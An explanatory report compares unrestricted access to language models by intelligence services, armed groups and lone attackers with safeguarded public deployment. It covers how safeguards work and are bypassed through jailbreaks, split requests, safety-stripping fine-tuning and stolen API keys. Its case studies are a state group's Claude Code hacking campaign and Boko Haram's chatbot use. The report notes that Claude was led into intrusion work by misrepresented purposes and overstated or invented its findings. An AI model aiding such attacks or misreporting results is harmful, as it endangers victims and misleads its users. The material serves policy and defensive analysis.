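# Unrestricted access to capable language models by intelligence services, armed groups and other threat actors, compared with safeguarded public deployment

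## What unrestricted access means and who might seek it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to the most capable models with limits known as safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, screen what users type and what the model produces, watch for patterns of abuse, sometimes ask for identification, and close the accounts of people who break the rules. Unrestricted access means using a capable model with few or no safeguards.

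A state intelligence service may get unrestricted access by building its own model or buying one on special terms. An armed group, or one person planning an attack, may get it by downloading a model that somebody else published. How much they gain over an ordinary customer depends first on where the safeguards are. Some are part of the model and are copied with it, while others run only on the provider's computers.

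### How a model comes to refuse

*Large Language Models and International Security*, a primer Puscas wrote for diplomats at the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model, much of it scraped from the web, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next fragment of text well. The resulting model has learned a good deal of chemistry, programming and military history but has not yet been trained to refuse requests.

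Fine-tuning, the second stage, shapes the model's behaviour. The developer trains the model on sample instructions paired with good responses. Human annotators then rank different answers by preference. A second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developer uses its scores as the reward signal to train the first model further. If annotators keep ranking a refusal above a set of bomb-making instructions, the model learns to refuse. Developers also collect "jailbreaks", prompts that get round the refusals, and train against those, but new ones keep appearing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), one crowd-sourced effort gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

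A safeguarded model can answer a request in part instead of refusing it outright. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The person may be preparing for the Fourth of July or building a bomb, and the wording doesn't show which. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to training based on whether the answer itself is safe, which allows a helpful but limited reply.

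Either way, the training changes how the model uses its knowledge but removes little of it. The main exception is data filtering, where the developer filters out hazardous material before pre-training so the model never learns it.

### What the provider adds

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. This gives the provider several more places to intervene. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one such arrangement. During a conversation, classifiers (other versions of Claude, each set up to detect a particular kind of violation) check the traffic. When one of them flags something, Anthropic can add instructions to the prompt to steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. Slower checks work across many conversations. Software summarises each exchange and analyses the summaries together,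 because an influence campaign may consist of requests that look harmless one at a time. Investigators also compare activity on the service with outside threat data and follow hacker forums.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. Over the same months it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The ban total covers every kind of rule-breaking, including use from unsupported regions, so it is a poor guide to how many dangerous people lost access. The company also asks some users for a passport or similar document and a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, this applies only to certain capabilities and checks, so it should not be routine for most people.

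Because the provider runs the model, it can change it quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters so strict that the question "What is protein?" moved a user to a less capable model. Within days the same question got a normal answer, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Such strict filters also make a model less useful to legitimate users.

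Sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), although success rates had been falling. Some attackers split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. A provider can also monitor only its own service, while OpenAI reports in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that threat actors typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different AI models at different points in an operation.

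### What is left when the weights leave

A model's weights are a file, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model without the original provider's classifiers or account bans. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts safeguards by whether they remain in place when this happens. Identity checks, filters on inputs and outputs, and oversight of deployment are lost because they require the developer to control the interface between user and model, while safety training and the effects of data filtering remain. The framework is a joint product of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own models' weights.

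A modest amount of further training can undo a model's safety training, producing what people call a stripped model. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data holds up better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences that developers add afterwards. However, Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never learned something dangerous can still use it when a user supplies the material, for instance through a search tool. Researchers also do not yet know which training content produces which capabilities.

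The loss is larger than the number of missing layers suggests. Developers of closed models often combine training, classifiers and policy enforcement, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes, so no single layer has to stop every misuse. A released model has only the layers built into it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of options for releasing models, from closed to open, which the following table summarizes.

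| Form of access | What an outsider can do | Example | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) | Everything |
| Hosted app | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 | Filter, monitor, change, withdraw |
| Programming interface | Build the model into other software | Claude 4 | Filter, monitor, change, withdraw |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Adjust the model for particular needs | GPT-5 | The same, with more ways for users to weaken refusals |
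| Open-weight | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 | Publish a newer version and hope people adopt it |
| Weights with data and code | Study and rebuild the training as well | BLOOM | Enforce a licence, with difficulty |

Developers can also combine these forms. They can give weights only to vetted researchers, or widen access in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first let security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then offered broader access through an interface, and finally published the full weights.

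Access becomes unrestricted when a developer releases a model's weights. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, lists three consequences. Others can customise the model in ways the developer never planned, the developer can no longer control or monitor its use, and users can run it on their own machines without sharing data with anyone. Hospitals and banks have good reason to want that privacy, but so do terrorist cells. The release can't be undone, because people who already have copies can pass them on even after a hosting site takes the model down. The French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it.

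### Five routes to a model with few limits

The easiest route is to use a hosted model and bypass its safeguards by rewording requests, splitting them up or misusing a fine-tuning service. The resulting access is unreliable and temporary. The provider may notice, may hold a record of the exchange, and can close the account and patch the weakness.

Downloading an open-weight model avoids all of that. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of downloader, from ordinary users who rely on off-the-shelf tools to organisations with resources like a developer's own. They argue that at the frontier the risk is concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill. But they add that a capable team can remove a model's safeguards once and republish it for everyone else. Whether this spreads the risk to amateurs probably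 depends on the model's size, because an amateur can run a small model at home but would need somebody else's hardware for a very large one. At the end of 2025, the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in general capability. Since nobody centrally monitors downloaded models, a thin public record of their misuse is weak evidence that little misuse occurs.

An actor with enough money can train its own model and decide what the model should refuse. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which almost no one except large companies and states can afford. Customising an existing model takes far less knowledge, money and computing power, and NTIA expected the difference to keep growing. Most intelligence services that want their own model will therefore probably take an open-weight model and train it further.

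State agencies can also obtain a government model by contract, meaning a version of a commercial model with different terms or fewer refusals. Military and intelligence organisations want such systems for analysis, planning and wargaming, according to Puscas. The provider remains involved, but most of the restraints are now in the contract, and what the provider can observe or switch off depends on the agreement and on whose computers the model runs.

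The last route is to steal a closed model, which is on average more capable than an open one. A thief would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that make companies careful. Some developers also keep a helpful-only model, an internal version that they never trained to refuse and use mainly for testing. Anyone who stole it would have no refusals to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though some thefts may have gone unnoticed or undisclosed. It also warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

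### Who might use them

"Threat actor" is a security term for a person, group or state body that might do harm, in this case with a model. The term is too broad to be very informative. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reviewed the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found most of them vague about who these actors are. Four describe no actor at all, and some refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without explaining either term. Magic is unusually specific and imagines a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars' worth of computing.

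Zhang proposes six attributes, each with four or five tiers:

- Technical sophistication is skill with AI itself. It runs from typing prompts into someone else's chatbot, through running one's own copy of a model, to altering the weights and beyond.
- Domain knowledge is what the actor already knows about the weapon or target without any help from AI.
- Organisational capacity starts with a lone individual or a cluster of up to four people and ends with an institution of a hundred or more that keeps its knowledge when members leave.
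- Operational infrastructure covers the equipment an actor already has, from a phone and the public internet to purpose-built laboratories or computing centres.
- Financial capacity is the money available to buy more, in bands from under $1,000 to over $10 million.
- Time horizon is how long the actor works towards the harm, preparation included, from less than a day to more than six months.

Zhang bases the money and time bands on real plots. The stabbing of the British MP Stephen Timms in 2010 cost the attacker about $75 at most. Of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million. In a database of American terrorism cases, one plot in five took ten days or less to plan and 98 percent finished within three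 years, although only 272 of the 1,360 cases had usable dates.

The scheme might apply to three kinds of actor as follows. The placements are illustrative, and real services, groups and individuals vary a great deal.

| Attribute | Intelligence service | Insurgent group | Lone attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Retrains models and alters weights | Uses public chatbots; may run a downloaded model | Types prompts into an existing chatbot |
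| Domain knowledge | Expert in many fields | Practised with its own weapons and terrain, thin elsewhere | Little, or some from reading |
| Organisation | Institution that outlasts its staff | Central command, dozens to hundreds of members | One person |
| Infrastructure | Large dedicated facilities | Its own bases and arms, ordinary computing | Phone, laptop, public internet |
| Money | Over $10 million | $50,000 to $10 million | Under $50,000, sometimes under $100 |
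| Time | Years | Years | Anything from hours to months |

An intelligence service could take any of the five routes. It already employs experts, so a model mainly saves it labour and lets it do more at once. The insurgent group has patience and fighters but few programmers, and would most plausibly use public chatbots or a model whose safeguards someone else has removed. The lone attacker may need a model to replace both colleagues and training, which is a very demanding use.

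Sorting people into tiers takes judgement. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiology graduate who has hardly used anything beyond consumer chatbots, yet Zhang places this person in the tier for people who run their own models. The scheme is most useful for making such assumptions visible so that others can dispute them.

### What a model can do and what it will do

Uplift is how much better someone does at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use, such as web search. Researchers measure it by giving a model to one group, withholding it from a similar group, and comparing the results. Uplift depends on the person as well as the model. A novice may learn a lot from an explanation that is no help to a chemist, but may be unable to act on advice that saves the chemist a month.

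Marginal risk is the risk that a model or release adds to what is already possible without it. NTIA applies a strict version to open-weight models, under which the risk must be greater than that from comparable closed models, greater than that from other technology, including search engines and smaller AI models, and beyond what already released open models make possible. On this test, a new downloadable model that writes convincing phishing emails adds no marginal risk if hosted models, ordinary software or last year's open models can write them just as readily. The weakness of this approach is that many small additions can each seem acceptable while the total risk grows, and people disagree about how much weight the approach should carry.

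Claims about marginal risk also need a date, because the baseline changes. In July 2024 NTIA stated that no model, open or closed, offered uplift for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what the internet already provided. By February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" with weapons of mass destruction. Such programs are much more capable than the novices this debate mostly focuses on, though failing to rule out such help is weaker than finding that the model provides it.

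Uplift depends on a model's capability and on which requests it answers, loosely called its willingness. The usual measure of willingness is the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Removing a model's safeguards raises that rate, to around nine in ten or more in some tests, but does not make the model more capable. A small model without safeguards may answer every question but get the difficult ones wrong, and each wrong answer still counts as compliance. A strong hosted model may refuse questions it could answer correctly. Further training can also raise capability if the actor has suitable data and skill, which is why Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from it. They also cite evidence that the gap between a model's dangerous capabilities with and without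 safeguards grows as models get larger, which would make removing safeguards matter more with each generation.

A report that some group "used AI" establishes very little on its own. Readers also need to know who the user was, what skills and resources the user already had, how they reached the model, and what they got from it that they could not have got otherwise. It also matters who could see what the user was doing and whether anyone could have taken the access away.

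## A state hacking group using a commercial coding agent: the 2025 Claude Code campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service and traced it to a group that was using Claude Code to break into other organisations' computers. Claude Code is a coding agent, a version of Claude connected to software that lets it run commands, read the results and choose the next step, for hours at a time. Programmers use it to write and repair code. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

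Anthropic labels the group GTG-1002. In a shorter summary of the case, Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but it didn't publish the evidence for that judgement. If the judgement is right, a well-resourced state group chose a commercial product with refusals and monitoring even though it could probably have run a downloaded model.

### Who did what

The operators built a software framework around Claude Code that assigned tasks, tracked progress and carried results from one stage to the next. They misrepresented their purpose to get Claude to cooperate. The work then divided roughly as follows.

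| Phase | Human operators | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Picked the organisations and started each campaign | Almost nothing |
| Reconnaissance | Gave general direction | Mapped the targets' systems, several targets at once |
| Getting in | Reviewed the findings and approved the break-in | Looked for weaknesses, then wrote and tested code to exploit them |
| Moving through the network | Approved the use of stolen passwords and access to the most sensitive systems | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened |
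| Taking data | Approved the final selection | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value |
| Keeping records | Used the records to resume work or hand it over | Wrote up what it had found and done |

In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes. Each campaign needed perhaps four to six important human decisions.

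The sorting may have been as useful to the group as the break-ins. A spy agency that steals a large database still has to find the few records it wants, which normally takes analysts' time. The written records also made it easier for one operator to take over from another. Anthropic found signs that the group gave other teams its access to some networks once the first intrusion had served its purpose.

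### What the 80 to 90 percent estimate measures

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests. At the busiest times Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a person at a keyboard. (Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second and corrected the figure the next day.) The pace is good evidence that a program was running Claude in a loop, but much weaker evidence about how difficult the work was or how well Claude did it.

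The percentage refers to effort. People still decided whom to attack, when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, and what to take. The percentage can't be a simple share of working time, because the operator's minutes come to only about 3 to 5 percent of the total in Anthropic's two examples. The 10 to 20 percent left for humans must therefore include something else, probably the work of setting up each campaign. Anthropic gives no formula and doesn't say whether the estimate includes building the framework.

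The estimate also doesn't measure uplift, because nobody has compared the campaign with what the same group could have done using its usual staff and software. The most likely gain is that a few operators could work on many targets at once.

### What held the campaign back

Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported login details that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its findings, which used up some of the time it had saved them. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

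Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggests that Claude's invented findings might explain why so few of the 30 attempts succeeded. The targets may also have had good defences, or Anthropic may have closed the accounts before the group had finished. A model with no safeguards would probably have invented findings too.

### What Anthropic could do because it hosted the model

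The first safeguard, Claude's training to refuse harmful requests, did not stop the operators. The second, detection of misuse, flagged their sustained activity only after the attacks had begun. Over the following ten days, Anthropic's investigators used Claude to help analyse the data and worked out the extent of the campaign. They banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and shared what they learned with the authorities. Anthropic then improved its classifiers for detecting hacking and began work on systems to catch autonomous attacks earlier.

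Almost all of this depended on the group's requests passing through Anthropic's computers. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines, the model's developer would have had no traffic to monitor, no accounts to close and no way to compile a list of victims. The victims would have had to discover the intruders themselves or hear about them from a government or security company.

Investigators might also never have learned that the hackers used AI. The May issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a 2026 criminal case in which analysts found attack code that exploited a previously unknown flaw. They concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped to produce the code, but they did not believe the model was Google's own Gemini, so they had no user records to consult. Their evidence was the code's textbook formatting, many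 explanatory comments and invented severity score, all of which a more careful attacker could have removed.

The bans cut the group off from Claude but couldn't remove it from networks it had already entered. In at least one case, Claude had created a hidden account that would let the group back in. The warning probably helped the affected organisations more than the bans did. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the group carried on with another company's model.

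The group's reasons for using Claude Code are unknown. It may have accepted the risk of detection to use a better model than it could download and to avoid having to supply the hardware.

### The critics

Many security specialists were skeptical. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quotes some who called the report "made up" and others who thought Anthropic had overstated the incident. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covers doubts about the 90% figure.

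The most serious complaint is that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers or traces of their tools. Investigators usually include these in accounts of hacking campaigns, and other organisations can search their own systems for them. As Murray points out, their absence left defenders unable to tell whether the group had attacked them as well. It also left outsiders with no independent way to check Anthropic's account. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods, has since added the campaign and describes the group as having a "likely China nexus". That entry does little to confirm Anthropic's account because it relies mostly on it.

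Critics also thought the methods were ordinary. The group relied overwhelmingly on free, publicly available security-testing tools, and many of the tasks in a break-in resemble the programming that Claude Code does every day. Anthropic accepts these facts but concludes that if a group can run a campaign like this by connecting a model to common tools, many other groups could do the same. This is reasonable, because the use of ordinary tools suggests that the AI did not invent new kinds of attack, but it could still have reduced the work needed for familiar ones.

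Anthropic's later work provides more of the kind of evidence missing from its account of the 2025 campaign. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) includes indicators of compromise for several new cases. Two months earlier, Microsoft had independently described the method of theft used in one of them. Neither the indicators nor Microsoft's description verifies the 2025 campaign, but they make it less likely that Anthropic invents such cases.

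### Whether the case proved typical

The campaign was unusual at the time. In October 2025 OpenAI was still finding that the threat actors it caught fitted AI into their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described how, in the last three months of 2025, AI had made threat actors more productive at researching targets and writing deceptive messages and malware.

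By May, the most common use was still research and troubleshooting, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. But its analysts had also seen a suspected Chinese group use AI agents, with little human oversight, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity company. The North Korean group APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them.

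In September Anthropic reported that the way of working it had documented in 2025 had spread to every class of actor it investigated. Two espionage cases are the closest comparisons:

- A Russian-speaking operator, whom Anthropic connects with the state hacking group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Drone technology was a particular interest. The group used AI at every stage, and when security software detected one of its tools, AI agents rebuilt the tool until the software no longer did. A person still made each targeting decision.
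- Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates at a university in Hunan, targeted about 50 organisations. Their agents searched for unknown flaws in security products around the clock and in one month produced more than a dozen possible finds. Anthropic calls this espionage but doesn't name a state sponsor.

Both groups divided the work much as GTG-1002 did. People chose the targets and reviewed the results, and Claude did most of the labour in between. But Anthropic notes that several of the most serious break-ins in its report came from operations in which a person directed every step, so more autonomy did not reliably mean more harm.

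Criminals and activists were working in much the same way, and Anthropic argues that they now differ from state groups more in intent than in sophistication. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports a similar warning from Google that month. If Anthropic and Google are right, a capable model helps a small group more than it helps an intelligence service that already had the staff.

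In November, Google went further, attributing what its analysts called the first fully automated AI cyberattack to Russian-speaking hackers (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The tools were fast but left obvious traces. Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, had predicted that trading stealth for speed would suit some states better than others. A service that wants to break into as much as possible can tolerate being noticed, while Western agencies tend to prefer slow, quiet work. The attacks themselves were familiar. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said they exploited unfixed problems with greater speed and scale (Mancini, 2026, *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*).

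Many state-linked users are not hackers. OpenAI's cases include a person associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, from which OpenAI learned of a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent. Investigators then found online activity consistent with some of the tactics the user had described. In June OpenAI banned two more clusters of accounts, probably based in China, for covert influence work. Those users had also asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, including details of how they tried to avoid exposure. People who use a hosted model for office work can reveal far more to its provider than a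 prohibited request does.

GTG-1002 was an early example of a pattern that became common among the serious hacking cases that providers publish. It is a poor guide to state-linked use as a whole, because Anthropic warns that it selects the most notable and novel cases. Groups that run their own models, including the Russian services that use open-weight ones, will also mostly be missing from providers' reports.

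### How well bans work

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a broader study published by Anthropic, compared a year of malicious activity on Claude with the MITRE catalogue. The study covered 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and 67.3 percent of them had used AI to write malicious software or similar tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The figures cover only accounts that Anthropic caught, and don't measure how many it missed or how many banned users came back.

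Attackers who lose their accounts can now return more easily. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes services that give threat actors anonymous access to leading models, as well as automated systems that keep registering new accounts. Other attackers steal access from legitimate customers. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that a customer's software uses to reach a model. Anthropic explains that a stolen key makes the attacker's activity look like the customer's, and the customer pays for it. SecurityBrief reports that an intruder inside a victim's cloud account switched on its AI services and requested more computing hardware to run them.

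Stolen access is less secure for an attacker than a private copy of a model, because the provider can cancel the key. But a ban is a weaker penalty for a group that can obtain another key than for an individual with one account.

Anthropic found no one using its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, for malicious hacking during the period its September report covers. Stronger safeguards may be the reason, though Mythos was also available to far fewer people.

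## An armed group using public chatbots: Boko Haram

Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria, used commercial models much as ordinary customers do, by asking a chatbot questions. The hackers in the Claude Code campaign, by contrast, were specialists who built their own software around a commercial model. Boko Haram's use was unusual in its organisation, which included foreign trainers, dedicated staff and rules about who could ask questions.

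Most of the public evidence comes from one study, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, which Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published in July 2026. Boko Haram emerged in the early 2000s, and the conflict around it has killed about 43,000 people and displaced about 3.1 million, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Its two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State's global network, and a group usually known by the initials JAS. Former members of the movement told Juelich that it had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

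### The witnesses

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members from both factions. The interviewees included former commanders, according to ASIS International. She had worked on the group for almost a decade, but she says in France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that getting people to talk still took a lot of trust building.

Juelich's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. But the accounts cover 2023 and 2024, and only one person could speak about 2025, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, a report from the news agency AFP. The chatbots described and their safeguards are therefore several generations behind today's.

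Testimony like this is good evidence about how the group worked. A commander who sat through a training session can say who taught it, who attended and what equipment the trainers brought. The accounts are also more credible because the witnesses come from two factions with little reason to coordinate their stories. Testimony is much weaker evidence about what a chatbot answered, or whether the answer was better than the results of a web search. People forget wording, and former fighters may have reasons to exaggerate or play down what they did. Commanders were also more likely than ordinary fighters to have seen the technology in use, so their accounts can't show how much the rest of the movement relied on it.

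The study still considerably changed what was known about how these groups use AI. As recently as June 2025, GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, described African terrorist groups' use of AI as "emerging, with little sophistication", and its example for ISWAP was editing videos and text. Researchers had mostly been working from what groups leave online, such as propaganda, and outsiders can't see when a member asks a chatbot about a broken engine. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own work had begun to uncover.

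### Trainers, units and accounts

Foreign operatives, some of them linked to the Islamic State, came to ISWAP's camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders how to use chatbots. About 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters attended one session, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the fullest published summary of the study. The trainers demonstrated the chatbots on a projector, brought laptops, set up accounts and gave help afterwards, including when a chatbot refused to answer. JAS members described similar training from other jihadist contacts.

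Both factions then created dedicated AI units. ASIS International puts their size at five to 20 people. The units worked behind the front line, where they questioned the chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained others. They also managed the accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms at once, with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria.

Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots. They passed questions to a commander or a member of the unit, who sent back the answers. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) explains that leaders gave access only to people they trusted and had trained, to keep control of it. This probably also reduced the number of people who could expose the group by using an account carelessly, but it made everyone else wait for answers.

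In Zhang's taxonomy, the group has little technical sophistication but a lot of organisational capacity. None of the reported uses required anyone to write software or alter a model. But a unit with its own devices, money and trainees can keep working if its most knowledgeable member dies or defects. It can also keep working after a ban because it has other subscriptions.

Juelich thinks the Islamic State has probably given similar training to its other affiliates, because it already passes other technical skills, such as flying drones, between its branches. This is an inference, since the interviews cover only Nigeria.

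### What the group asked about

Former members described using chatbots before, during and after attacks. The table groups the reported uses by purpose. Its last column is a judgement about such requests in general, which matters because a safeguard can act only on what a provider can see.

| Purpose | Reported use | Would the request look harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Attack planning, logistics, explosives | Explosives and attack planning, yes; logistics, rarely |
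| Equipment | Identifying captured hardware, maintenance and repair | Sometimes, for weapons; rarely, for vehicles |
| Tactics | Size and coordination of units, changes during an operation | Depends on how the user describes the situation |
| Security | Keeping the group's activities hidden | Rarely; many people ask for privacy advice |
| Review | Working out what went wrong and what to change | Depends on how much the user reveals |

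The safeguards failed most clearly on explosives. Former members said that chatbots had helped make the group's bombs more powerful, and Juelich told AFP that safeguards should have prevented this. The chatbots refused some requests, but members described the refusals as manageable because trained users could often get round them, change accounts or try another company's product. "We are only as strong as the weakest one," Juelich says of AI providers in Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

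The safeguards are harder to blame for much of the rest of the table. A company can't sensibly refuse to explain vehicle maintenance because some of the people asking are insurgents. It might still notice an account that asks about engines one day, captured equipment the next and troop movements the day after, but that requires slower monitoring across many conversations. If a group spreads its questions over six companies' products, each company sees only part of the pattern.

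### The motorcycles and the trench

The Nigerian army digs trenches around its bases, and ISWAP fighters who attacked on motorcycles could not cross them. One former member told Juelich that the group had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film and used AI to learn how to do the same.

Ingram's newsletter article *The Handler Was the App* retells the case from the study. A commander told a chatbot which motorcycles the group had and how far they needed to jump, and the chatbot replied with a series of steps. Mechanics modified the motorcycles, and the riders dug practice trenches, filled them with broken glass and fire, and kept jumping. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Ingram writes that the group then took the base, but the former member whom AFP quotes says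 only that "the next time we attacked, we could jump".

The chatbot's answer was one of several things the group needed to cross a trench. The idea came from a film. The group already had motorcycles, mechanics, somewhere to practise out of the army's sight, and riders who would keep trying after watching others die. Its leaders were willing to lose 18 men to get eight across. The same answer might not have helped someone without those things.

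It's hard to judge the advice from the result. Eighteen deaths may mean that the instructions were poor, or that they were reasonable and the stunt was very dangerous, particularly over fire and glass. The trench jump involved a great deal of trial and error even with AI, although another former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

The safeguards did not really fail here, either. Juelich herself told AFP that a question about jumping a motorcycle over a trench is not necessarily sinister. Stunt riders ask it too. A model without safeguards would have given the group nothing more unless it had better information about motorcycles.

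### How much difference it made

According to HSToday, the study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's capability, and Juelich doesn't claim that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. ASIS International quotes a stronger passage, which says that gains in recruitment, intelligence and communication combined to allow coordinated drone attacks that would be "impossible with any single enhancement alone". That is hard to reconcile with HSToday's account if the passage is about Boko Haram's own attacks, and interviews alone can't support such a strong claim.

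Nobody has compared the factions with similar units that had no chatbots. The effect of chatbots is even harder to isolate because the foreign operatives who introduced them were experienced jihadists who brought equipment and advice at the same time. A faction that fought better in 2024 than in 2022 may therefore have improved for several reasons.

A former fighter said the group once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60 of them, and that it learned with the help of AI that sending 20 sometimes makes more sense. The chatbot may well have suggested smaller units, but a commander who has just lost 60 men has a strong reason to reconsider his methods anyway. The fighter's account is good evidence that the group consulted a chatbot about tactics and took the advice seriously, though poor evidence that it would have kept sending 200 men without that advice.

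Juelich thinks chatbots offer something new because they give step-by-step instructions and answer specific questions, which a manual or a video can't do. This seems right, and it suggests that a group would gain most when it has no expert to ask, for example when it has just captured unfamiliar equipment. For that group, a chatbot is closer to a substitute for an expert. But the group still has to recognise wrong answers, and with weapons a mistake may be fatal.

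Some former members also said that the group had considered weapons capable of mass casualties, or that they themselves were open to them. Nothing in the interviews suggests that the group used AI to pursue such weapons. Its reported uses of AI were conventional, and several specialists who commented on the study think that such uses deserve more attention. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) says that AI labs' hiring, risk reports and grants show much more concern about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than about conventional attacks, although bombs have often killed more people than the worst chemical terrorist attack.

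### Why public chatbots

In theory, an open-weight model with its refusals removed would have suited Boko Haram better than a public chatbot. Hadley (2026), who runs the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, makes this argument in general terms in *Guardrails Under Test*. Terrorists tend to favour technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and such a model on a private computer has those qualities and is also hard to detect.

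The group had laptops, internet access and technically capable friends abroad, so it could presumably have obtained such a model. Two of the chatbots it used, Meta AI and DeepSeek, come from companies that publish model weights. No published account explains why the group kept using the hosted versions, but the interviews suggest some reasons.

The simplest explanation is that the hosted chatbots worked. If trained users could usually get an answer, the group had little to gain by removing refusals. It also learned from people who taught these products and supplied the subscriptions, and organisations often keep using whatever their teachers used. Running a good model privately would have required suitable hardware, power in a war zone and someone who could repair the equipment. In 2023 and 2024, models that fit on a laptop were also considerably weaker than those available by subscription.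 A chatbot subscription is also reliable and inexpensive, and CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* notes that terrorist groups typically prefer methods with those qualities.

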